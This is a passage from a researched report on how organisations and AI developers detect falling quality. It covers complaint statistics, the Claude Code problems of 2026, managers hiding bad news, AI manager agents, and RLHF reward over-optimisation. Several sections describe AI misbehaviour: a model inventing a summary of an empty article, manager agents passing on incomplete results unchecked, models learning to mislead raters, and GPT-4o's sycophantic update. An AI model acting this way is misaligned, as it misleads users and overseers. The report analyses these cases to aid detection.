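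Sorting the complaints by server could have shortened the delay considerably. In the example, 800 requests would normally produce fewer than two complaints a day, and with the fault they produce nearly ten. If the company counted complaints about those requests separately, the formula would give a delay of less than a day. If it watched a hundred such groups and required false alarms in each to be a hundred times rarer, the delay would still be only about 30 hours. However, someone has to think of the right groups beforehand and have permission to link a complaint to the server that produced the answer.

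### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. On 23 April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default level of reasoning | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
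| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first change was deliberate. Anthropic lowered the default effort from "high" to "medium" because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and after more complaints the company decided it had made the wrong trade-off. Anthropic therefore spent much of the 34 days deciding what to do about a known change, and no statistical test would have shortened that time.

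With the second change, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, to make it cheaper to resume the session. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and seemed forgetful and repetitive.

The code had passed reviews by people and by software, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The tests missed the bug partly because it appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, one running only inside the company and the other changing how the program displayed Claude's reasoning. The second suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

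The third change was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, usually, 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic withdrew the limit as soon as it had this result. A drop on one test is weak evidence of how much worse the tool was for an ordinary user.

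These were product faults and trade-offs, as were the server problems of 2025. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes a model gaming a target. The word limit comes closest, since it gave Claude a number to meet and the code got worse, but Claude was following an instruction and Anthropic wanted shorter replies. In OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025, by contrast, training on users' approval helped to make a model flatter them. Anthropic's cases are still relevant to detection delay, because its test results looked acceptable while quality that the tests didn't measure was falling.

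Anthropic again said that the first reports were hard to tell from normal variation. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. It has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions separately for each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the exact public version.

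Some customers thought the company had been slow to believe them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told *Forbes* that his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52 per cent of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51 per cent. Those figures compare different models and hardly differ, so they aren't evidence of a decline during March and April.

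Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to save computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* also links such changes to an industry-wide shortage. Anthropic told Nolan that its infrastructure was under strain but that the problems had specific technical causes, and it denies ever intentionally degrading its models. Outsiders can't fully check these claims. The lower reasoning setting did save computing power, which fits either explanation.

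### Users who become harder to please

After Anthropic announced the fixes, one user told the company that Claude Code had still been "barely usable" for the past few days. There may have been another fault, or weeks of trouble may have made people notice mistakes they would once have ignored.

Complaints of this kind are older than Claude Code. According to The Decoder, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and OpenAI denied significantly changing its models after release. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, test whether people can become harsher towards models that haven't changed. They acknowledge that products do change, and cite earlier research which found that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than in March.

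Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say both are bad. Chen and colleagues selected 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and overall from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

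In 2024, the stronger model's share among voters who picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. If the models had become worse at different rates, voters' choices between them should have changed too. People seem to have kept the same view of which answer was better, but either raised their standard for an acceptable one or started looking more closely for mistakes. We can't tell which from the votes.

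A change in who was voting doesn't explain the whole rise. Voters who used the site for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived earlier. Chen and colleagues identify voters by network address, so some of these voters may be several people in one office, but shared addresses alone wouldn't produce a steady rise.

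A more serious alternative explanation is that the questions got harder. Adjusting for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and it is still 1.30 points for easy questions in English. But the records don't include the text of the prompts, so people may have been asking for more in ways that these labels miss. The trend also varies from about 1 to 2.6 points across the checks Chen and colleagues ran, so its direction is more certain than its size.

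Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4 per cent in May 2023 to 20.6 per cent in August 2024. The models improved so much in that time that a typical later model would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical earlier one. Chen and colleagues think that users judge each answer by what they have come to expect from AI in general, so an unchanged model would look worse as other models improved. Their data fit this explanation, but the average quality of the models rose almost linearly with time, so anything else that grew over the same months would fit as well.

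The monthly rise of 1.71 points is a tenth of the average share of 17.1 per cent. If baseline complaints in the earlier example grew at the same pace, from 200 a day to 220 after a month, the running total would pass 176 and set off the alarm in about a month, even if there were no fault. This is only an illustration, because people who volunteer a complaint may behave differently from people whom a website asks for a verdict.

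Chen and colleagues also show how to remove most of the drift. For each of eighteen frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change in harshness from pairs that didn't include it. Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen appeared to be getting significantly worse, at an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the change in the other pairs reduced the average to 0.19. An AI company could do something similar by continuing to serve an old, fixed version to a few users. If complaints per request rose equally for the old and current versions, the users had probably changed. A rise for the current version alone would suggest a fault.

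Without such a comparison, a company could use the study as an excuse to ignore its users. The study's data end in August 2024, and the people who complained about Claude a year later were right. A slow drift in standards also can't easily explain a single-day jump in reports like the one on 29 August 2025.

### What public outage reports can add

People outside the company cannot see its complaint records, but they can look at sites such as Downdetector, where the public reports problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by the network-measurement company Ookla of 3.72 million American reports about four AI services and two cloud providers between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla counts a day as a disruption day when a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

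The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. These figures are useful because they show sudden outages clearly and the companies being judged don't collect them.

They are much less suitable for detecting a fall in quality. In the hypothetical service, if 1 per cent of users reported a problem, even an update that spoiled every answer would raise complaints only from 200 to 1,200 a day. That is six times the usual number, but it wouldn't count as a disruption day. A person who can't log in has an obvious reason to visit Downdetector, whereas someone who gets a subtly wrong answer may not notice the error.

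Growth also distorts the count. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, after which Ookla saw a steady level of reports as more people used it. Those early months make up about 40 per cent of the period, so Claude's median day is probably one of its quieter days since July. A service that became popular during the period can therefore exceed ten times its median more easily than one that was already popular at the start. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it had the highest single-day total of any of the AI services, with about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

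Reports about Claude nearly tripled from February to March 2026, the month the Claude Code problems began. Nolan mentions outages and rapidly growing use around the same time, and either could have caused the increase without any change in answer quality. Identifying the cause would require Anthropic's own complaint records, sorted by product, version and date, along with the number of requests for each.

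## How layers of management filter bad news

The people who could correct a failure may never see the evidence of it, even when that evidence is clear in the company's records. Suppose the support desk has ten workers, and a director tells its manager that the desk must close 300 tickets a day, so he sets each worker a target of 30. A worker who closes 30 tickets can solve only 15 of them, so the desk now solves 150 a day instead of 200. The manager is both the workers' principal and the director's agent, and the complaints come to him rather than to the director. If he tells her in June that a dozen customers received useless replies, he also has to admit that the figures he has been sending her since March were misleading.

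The extra layer of management matters because the manager's own target affects how hard he pushes his workers, and because he decides how much of what he learns to report to his superiors.

### A supervisor who counts faulty pieces

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In the main example, the worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the supervisor, an engineer, counts the faults in a sample. The principal sees only that the pieces have been delivered.

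If the worker can't secretly reward the engineer, the principal can get an honest count of faults by paying the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the principal can reduce the worker's pay for each fault. Suppose the deduction is £10 and the engineer finds three faults. Reporting them costs the worker £30 and gains the engineer nothing. If the worker can do the engineer a favour that costs less than £30, both are better off if the engineer reports no faults in return.

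Paying the engineer for each reported fault would fail here because the worker and engineer can share the money. At £5 per fault, they still lose £5 between them whenever the engineer reports one, so they do better to hide it. At £15 they gain £5, so the worker profits from making faulty pieces as long as the engineer shares the reward. Tirole concludes that in this extreme example the principal can't get the information at any price and wouldn't hire the engineer.

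The favours are rarely money, because a payment would be evidence of the deal. Workers can instead avoid strikes and unrest, not take complaints over the foreman's head, and blame senior management when things go wrong. Tirole's evidence for this is mostly casual observation and other people's research. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their employees and that it was very hard to get information from them about their own shops.

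A supervisor can also keep bad news from superiors without making a false report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes misrepresenting what an inspection found from agreeing beforehand not to inspect. For example, a support manager who has stopped reading the replies can truthfully tell the director that he hasn't seen any bad ones.

Known cases of collusion probably understate the problem because, as Tirole points out, organisations that expect biased answers may stop asking. He notes that firms seldom ask foremen to estimate how hard their workers try. Similarly, a director may never ask the manager about the quality of replies because the manager has always given the same answer.

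### When the top still finds out

The engineer's report is worthless in that example partly because the principal has nothing to compare it with. If she can also see some outcome that depends on quality, she can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which gives him a reason to demand good work. This fully solves the problem if the outcome captures everything that affects her income and the supervisor doesn't mind risk, because he can bear all the gains and losses, like the owner of a franchise. But most supervisors do mind risk, and outcomes such as reopened tickets or loan defaults arrive late.

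Secret understandings are also harder to maintain between people who don't expect to deal with each other for long. Tirole thinks this helps explain why large organisations encourage managers to change jobs internally, and why they hire consultants who know less about the business than its own staff. Managers who have just moved are often more willing to report problems, but less able to spot them because they don't know which instructions are out of date or which workers cut corners.

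A supervisor's long relationship with the principal can have the opposite effect. A professor who overpraises every student will eventually lose credibility with employers. Tirole doubts this is usually enough. The worker knows immediately whether the supervisor has kept his side of the bargain, while the principal may need years to judge the supervisor's loyalty. Senior people also tend to change jobs more often than junior ones, so the supervisor may have known the workers for much longer than the principal.

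The principal can also bypass the supervisor by inspecting the work herself or sending auditors, but auditors can enter into the same kind of bargain.

### Pressure that passes downwards

Tirole's engineer has no production target of his own. Andersson (2004), in *A Trickle-Down Theory of Incentives with Applications to Privatization and Outsourcing*, studies a manager who does have a financial stake in the result. In the simplest version, the principal pays the manager a share $\beta$ of each pound saved, and the manager chooses the share $m$ that goes to the worker. The best choice for the manager is

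$$m = \frac{\beta}{1 + rv},$$

where $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk and $v$ is the amount of luck in the result. If $rv = 1$ and the manager earns 80p per pound saved, the worker gets 40p. If the principal cuts the manager's rate to 40p, the worker's falls to 20p, even though the principal never sees the worker's contract.

Andersson then adds quality as a second task that competes with saving money, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The principal can pay the manager for quality too, but the effect is easiest to see when she doesn't and quality is impossible to measure. If $\kappa$ is the degree to which the tasks compete, Andersson's formulas imply that each unit of effort on saving money takes $\kappa$ units away from quality. Halving the manager's reward for savings halves the worker's effort on savings, and therefore also the loss of quality. More generally, Andersson shows that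 when quality is hard enough to measure, weaker rewards for the manager's savings lead the worker to put more effort into quality.

He applies this to the choice between employing a manager and hiring an outside contractor. He assumes that contractors keep what they save and that employers give their own managers weaker incentives. A company that outsources its support desk for a fixed fee would then get lower costs and more stock replies. If the tasks compete, keeping the work in-house becomes more attractive the more easily the manager can distort the quality figures. Where such distortion is possible, keeping the work in-house also becomes more attractive as quality becomes more valuable.

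The manager sees an undistorted measure of quality, while the principal sees one that he can inflate. Spending effort $d$ on inflating it costs him $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$ and raises the figure by $qd$. If she pays him $\beta_2$ per unit of reported quality, his best choice is $d = q\beta_2$, which makes the figure too high by $q^2\beta_2$. With $q = 1$, a reward of 0.5 per unit inflates the figure by 0.5, and doubling the reward doubles the error. Paying the support manager for good satisfaction scores would thus encourage him both to improve the replies and to choose which customers receive the survey.

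The principal in this model knows $q$, so she can subtract the inflation and is not deceived, but she cannot reward quality as strongly as she would like. A real director seldom knows how easily her managers can adjust a figure, so she may take the inflated number at face value. Andersson also leaves out collusion between the manager and the worker, which is Tirole's main concern.

Managers may favour some tasks for reasons unrelated to pay. *Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2016) describes a shop manager who cares a great deal about the shop's reputation for service, while headquarters sees only sales. A salesman paid by sales will neglect service, and one paid according to the manager's evaluation will neglect sales. Headquarters can get a better balance by paying a bonus only if he both meets a sales target and gets a good evaluation. This works less well if the manager rarely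 sees the salesman's work or if the salesman can easily fake the figures. It also can't fully restore the balance if the figures are biased towards the same task as the manager, but less strongly. A support manager whose promotion depends on closed tickets favours the same work that the ticket count measures, so adding his opinion of each worker to the count would give customers little protection.

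### Losing evidence without hiding it

Managers can lose evidence of a fault even when they aren't trying to hide anything. In the earlier example of an AI service, a fault raised complaints from 200 to 208 a day, and the simple formula gave a detection delay of about 44 days. Suppose ten regional managers each receive a tenth of the complaints and tell head office only about a rise that stands out in their own region. Each would see an average of 20.8 complaints a day instead of 20, and by the same formula would need about 440 days to detect the fault. The first manager to raise an alarm would probably do so sooner, but the ten together would also raise ten times as many false alarms as a single manager.

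Selective filtering delays detection more than random losses do. If half of all complaints are lost on the way to head office, the delay rises from 44 days to 87. If managers pass on every ordinary complaint but only half of those about the fault, the delay is 174 days, although head office still receives 98 per cent of all complaints. If three layers of managers each do this, only one extra complaint a day reaches head office, and the formula gives a delay of more than seven years. The formula overestimates the delay for such small changes, and the company would almost certainly have heard about the fault some other way by then.

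Managers have a reason to withhold bad news that reflects on their own judgement, even if nobody offers them a favour for doing so. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) mentions research on bank loan officers who kept bad news from their superiors because it would have shown that they had misjudged a borrower's risk.

### Sales managers close to their quotas

Benson's study measures what managers do when their personal targets conflict with the company's interests. It uses records from 244 firms that bought the same sales-tracking software, covering 7,492 sales managers and 61,092 of their subordinates between 2008 and 2011. A sales manager's quota usually depends on the team's total sales. Nearly four times as many quotas were exceeded by less than 5 per cent as were missed by less than 5 per cent.

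Dismissing a weak salesperson helps a company in the long run if the replacement is better, but it reduces sales in the short run because a new business-to-business salesperson typically needs six to twelve months to become fully productive. A manager who is close to an annual quota therefore has a personal reason to wait. Benson compares how many of the bottom quarter of salespeople left in each of the last three months of the financial year.

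| Would the manager meet the annual quota? | Weak salespeople leaving each month |
|---|---|
| Only if this salesperson stayed | 5.6% |
| No, in either case | 18.6% |
| Yes, in either case | 22.2% |

Relatively few salespeople were decisive in this way, so the overall effect is smaller than these gaps suggest. Benson estimates that 15 per cent fewer weak salespeople left in the final quarter than would have otherwise. About a fifth of the missing departures took place early in the next financial year, and the rest never happened. In the published version, Benson (2015) says that most of the weak salespeople were kept indefinitely.

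Managers can also lower a subordinate's quota. This is meant to compensate for bad luck, but it can also restore the motivation of someone who has fallen too far behind to keep trying. Benson attributes 13 per cent of the reductions in the tenth and eleventh months to managers being within 10 per cent of their own quotas. The range of 13 to 15 per cent in the study's summary combines this figure with the one for departures.

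The records don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, so some salespeople may have chosen to stay for a share of the team's success. That seems unlikely to explain much, since a typical weak salesperson's variable pay, including team incentives, came to only 4 per cent of salary in that quarter. A general rise in demand is also an unlikely explanation, because once Benson excluded salespeople whose sales were decisive for their own manager, departures didn't fall significantly when a neighbouring team's manager was close to a quota.

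This study shows managers using authority that the company had given them for a good reason, not lying to their superiors, since the sales were real. According to Benson, companies let managers decide whom to keep because managers can tell a poor salesperson from one who was given a poor territory. Their superiors lack this knowledge, so they have difficulty checking the decision. The director sees that the team met its quota and kept a weak salesperson, but not the sales that a better recruit would have made the following year.

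### A sales unit that looked successful

Deception was much more direct in a telecommunications company where a researcher spent 15 months. *Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (den Nieuwenboer, Vieira da Cunha and Treviño, 2017) reports that middle managers in a desk sales unit coerced their subordinates into misleading upper management about the unit's performance. The researcher shadowed workers for 273 days, observed managers for 20 days and conducted 105 formal interviews, according to Penn State's *Middle managers may turn to unethical behavior to face unrealistic expectations*.

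The company had about 10,000 employees and wanted to move sales work from travelling staff to people at desks. Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling* puts the extra cost of the travelling staff at $225 per customer contact. The desk teams had targets for sales and for related work such as cold calls and customer plans. They lacked the training, product knowledge and time to meet these targets, and there weren't enough customers. The managers' bonuses depended on their teams' results.

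The managers found ways to meet the reporting requirements. They counted internal calls and emails as sales calls to customers, and some logged calls that nobody made. They took credit for sales made by the travelling staff and reported orders as completed sales. They told workers to copy the same plan from one customer to another, knowing that hardly anyone would check. They also kept the flow of sales data looking normal, since a sudden jump might have attracted attention.

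Many workers wanted to abandon the targets, and some tried to resist. Managers rewarded those who cooperated and publicly shamed those who were reluctant. The pressure came from the supervisor, whereas in Tirole's account the worker and the supervisor both gain by hiding poor work. Rotating managers more often might not have helped, because a new manager would have faced the same impossible targets, and managers were already learning tricks from each other.

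The researchers didn't see any manager tell senior management that the targets were unrealistic. Treviño, quoted by Penn State, explains that people in organisations are fearful and mostly keep quiet. Bonuses and fear of losing their jobs gave these managers particular reason to keep quiet. The first false report also makes later honesty harder, because a manager who admits that this month's figures are wrong invites questions about last month's.

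The false figures affected staffing as well as bonuses. Senior managers believed that the desk teams were succeeding, so they cut back the travelling sales force, which had been producing some of the sales credited to the desks. The company also saved less than it thought. The strategy is the reason the unit was told to succeed, so a director in this position can't safely use the unit's reported success as evidence that the strategy is working.

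### Whether it took an outsider

The researcher discovered the deception by accident while studying a new computer system for sales. Workers could have revealed it too, since everyone in the unit knew about it and the managers had to work to keep the news from reaching other departments. But the company had no safe way for workers to report it without going through their managers. There was evidence to support such a report, though it isn't clear that senior management would have believed it.

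In Insurance Journal's *How Middle Managers Coerce Employees into Deceiving Upper Management* (2017), den Nieuwenboer says senior management's big mistake was not checking that people were doing the work behind the reported numbers. Reading a few dozen customer plans side by side would have exposed the copying. The middle managers had chosen these tricks partly because they expected no such check.

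Customers, by contrast, were badly placed to raise the alarm because they had no way of knowing that the company kept sales plans about them, let alone that one customer's plan was identical to another's. A customer whom the travelling staff served well also had no reason to complain when a desk team took the credit. Fire-alarm oversight would therefore probably have missed this failure, although a patrol could have found hundreds of false entries in the company's own system.

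The main limit of this evidence is that it comes from one unit in one company. Treviño thinks managers often face unachievable goals like these, but an ethnography can't show how often. Ethical Systems and Penn State both compare the case with the sales misconduct at the American bank Wells Fargo. The comparison is reasonable with respect to unrealistic targets, but it doesn't show who at the bank knew about the misconduct or whether middle managers there hid it in the same way.

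### AI systems that manage other AI systems

Companies can now give an AI system a goal and let it divide the work among other AI systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies ideas from human organisations to such arrangements. One is the authority gradient, an aviation term for differences in rank or experience that stop people from communicating properly, as when a junior co-pilot notices a mistake and says nothing. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar trouble among AI agents, because models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them, and so may be reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another system.

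They also worry that a small misunderstanding at the start of a long chain of delegation can travel all the way down, because each agent may carry out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule. They propose building agents that recognise when an acceptable-looking request is ambiguous and stop to question it or ask a person. The proposal is based on human organisations and earlier AI research, and it doesn't establish how often such chains fail.

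Evidence can also get lost when results are reported back up the hierarchy. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) describe a manager agent that breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to human or AI workers and keeps the user informed. The manager agent can see the list of tasks, their status and the messages about them, but it may not see the finished work or the workers' detailed logs unless it chooses to inspect them.

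Suppose a user asks for a quarterly report for a client, an example Masters and colleagues also use. One AI worker collects the figures, another writes the text and a third adapts it for the client. The first can't open one of the files, so it reuses the previous quarter's figure, records this in its log and marks the task as complete. The second writes a confident paragraph about stable sales. The manager agent tells the user that all three tasks are finished, which is true. Neither the manager nor the user has opened the log, which contains the only sign of the problem.

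No worker in this example had to deceive anyone. A worker might also invent results, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did when it summarized an empty article in the test described earlier. If the manager agent checks only that a summary exists, the user receives the same positive message in both cases.

Whether the manager agent looks more closely may depend on how its developer scores it. Masters and colleagues allow its reward to include time and cost as well as quality. Suppose that reading a log costs one point and always reveals a bad result. One task in 20 goes wrong, and the manager loses 50 points if the user notices. If the user notices one bad result in five, reading a log saves the manager an average of

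$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 50 = 0.5 \text{ points},$$

which is less than it costs. If the user noticed every bad result, reading the log would save 2.5 points and be well worth it. A manager that maximised this score would therefore inspect its workers only if the user inspected the manager's results often enough. The same calculation applies to a human manager, although a person may also check out of pride or habit.

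Masters and colleagues tested manager agents based on GPT-5 in 20 simulated workflows. The agents struggled to reach the goal quickly while respecting the constraints. This suggests that quality could suffer if a user rewarded only speed and completion, but it doesn't show how often the agents left bad news out of their reports. Newer models may manage the work better.

Two differences between AI and human teams affect the comparison with Tirole. An AI worker can't offer its manager a quiet life or a future job, and its developer can keep a complete log of its actions, whereas much of what happens in an office goes unrecorded. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) warn against treating these systems as if they were human organisations, and note that users have only a partial or indirect view of what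 each agent does. A complete log improves that view only if someone reads it, and users who delegate the management as well as the work probably want to avoid reading logs.

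## AI systems scored by human approval

A support worker whose pay depends on next month's complaints has a reason to write better replies today. A trained model doesn't respond to a later penalty in this way. Developers shape its behaviour during training by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. A complaint that arrives afterwards has no effect unless developers use it to train the model again. Threatening a penalty in the model's instructions might change its answers, but the effect would be the same whether or not the penalty followed.

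Suppose a bad reply earns the model a rating $g$ points higher than a good one. As at the support desk, one failure in five leads to a complaint, after an average of 30 days. If the developers wait 30 days before training on a batch of replies, they receive complaints in time about $0.2 \times 0.63$, or about 13 per cent, of the bad ones. They then have to deduct about $8g$ per complaint to make bad replies score worse on average. The support worker who stays another 60 days needs a similar penalty, but developers can deduct as many points as they like.

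A company that updates a model can change every conversation at once, whereas a support worker who starts sending useless replies doesn't change how colleagues work. The company can also restore last month's version within a day or so, which no employer can do with a person. It can give the old and new versions the same thousand questions, or repeat one conversation with a single detail changed, but replaying a case helps only if someone has thought of the right case to replay. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents, because the agents act at great speed and scale and people can't easily interpret their decisions.

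### How a reward model replaces the raters

Training may involve far more answers than developers could pay people to read, so they train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict human judgements. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person chooses the better one. The developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
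3. They train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)})$, where $r$ is the score. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.
4. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step can run many times without a person reading anything.

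A simpler alternative to the last step is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want, such as a correct answer, from what a hurried person approves and what the reward model predicts. A fall in quality can go unnoticed if the reward model mispredicts the person's approval or the person misjudges the answer.

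### Where more optimisation stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is heavily optimised against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked both scores. In this report, the smaller model's score is the proxy and the gold model's score is the true score.

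They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The *KL divergence* compares the probabilities that the new model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$ give to the new model's answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

It is zero if the two models are identical. Gao and colleagues set $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and found that the true score followed

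$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where the second curve is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ reflects how fast the score first improves and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation counts against it. The values depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

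For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The table's values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ are invented, and the proxy score is assumed to equal $d$ for simplicity.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

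A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell that 150 answers was the best place to stop. If $\beta$ were half as large, the true score would still be rising at 60,000 answers, and the proxy column would look the same. The developer needs some independent measurements of the true score, though perhaps not many. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

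A stopping point found with one method is of little use for another, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement. Many developers also penalize distance from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, and it didn't improve the true score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

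Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy were the true score plus independent noise, and both had the same bell-shaped distribution, each extra point on the proxy would raise the true score by half a point on average, so the true score would never fall. The reward model's errors must therefore follow some other pattern.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and their gold standard was itself an imitation of human raters. They measure how badly a reward model can mispredict a rater's judgments, but not the rater's own mistakes.

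*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. The study used GPT-4's judgments as its true score, so it also had no human standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how far developers should go with a given amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

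$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

$M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves slowly as the number of draws rises. Increasing $M$ from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent. The KL limit should therefore grow in line with $\log M$, since a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. But the right limit also depends on how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to others, which developers would have to estimate for their own data.

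### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too ready to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. OpenAI's account doesn't give this detail.

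Changes that seem harmless when tested separately can cause harm together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 60 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.68. A change that cuts this weight to 50 per cent leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.75 to 0.70, so a separate test of that change shows no problem. Two such changes cut the weight to 40 per cent, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70. Training then pushes the model towards flattery in every conversation where the same comparison holds.

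Before the release, results generally looked good in both OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions, and its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The company went ahead with the release because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

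Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, adds that staff knew the winning candidate as "HH". Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. OpenAI, however, says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. The accounts agree that people who had used the model had doubts and that the company gave more weight to the numbers.

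The Decoder and Lambert differ more on motive. The Decoder says that management put engagement first, while Lambert regards the episode as an error in training and evaluation. He reports that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about user retention. Both accounts could be true, since the people who train a model may not be the ones who decide to release it.

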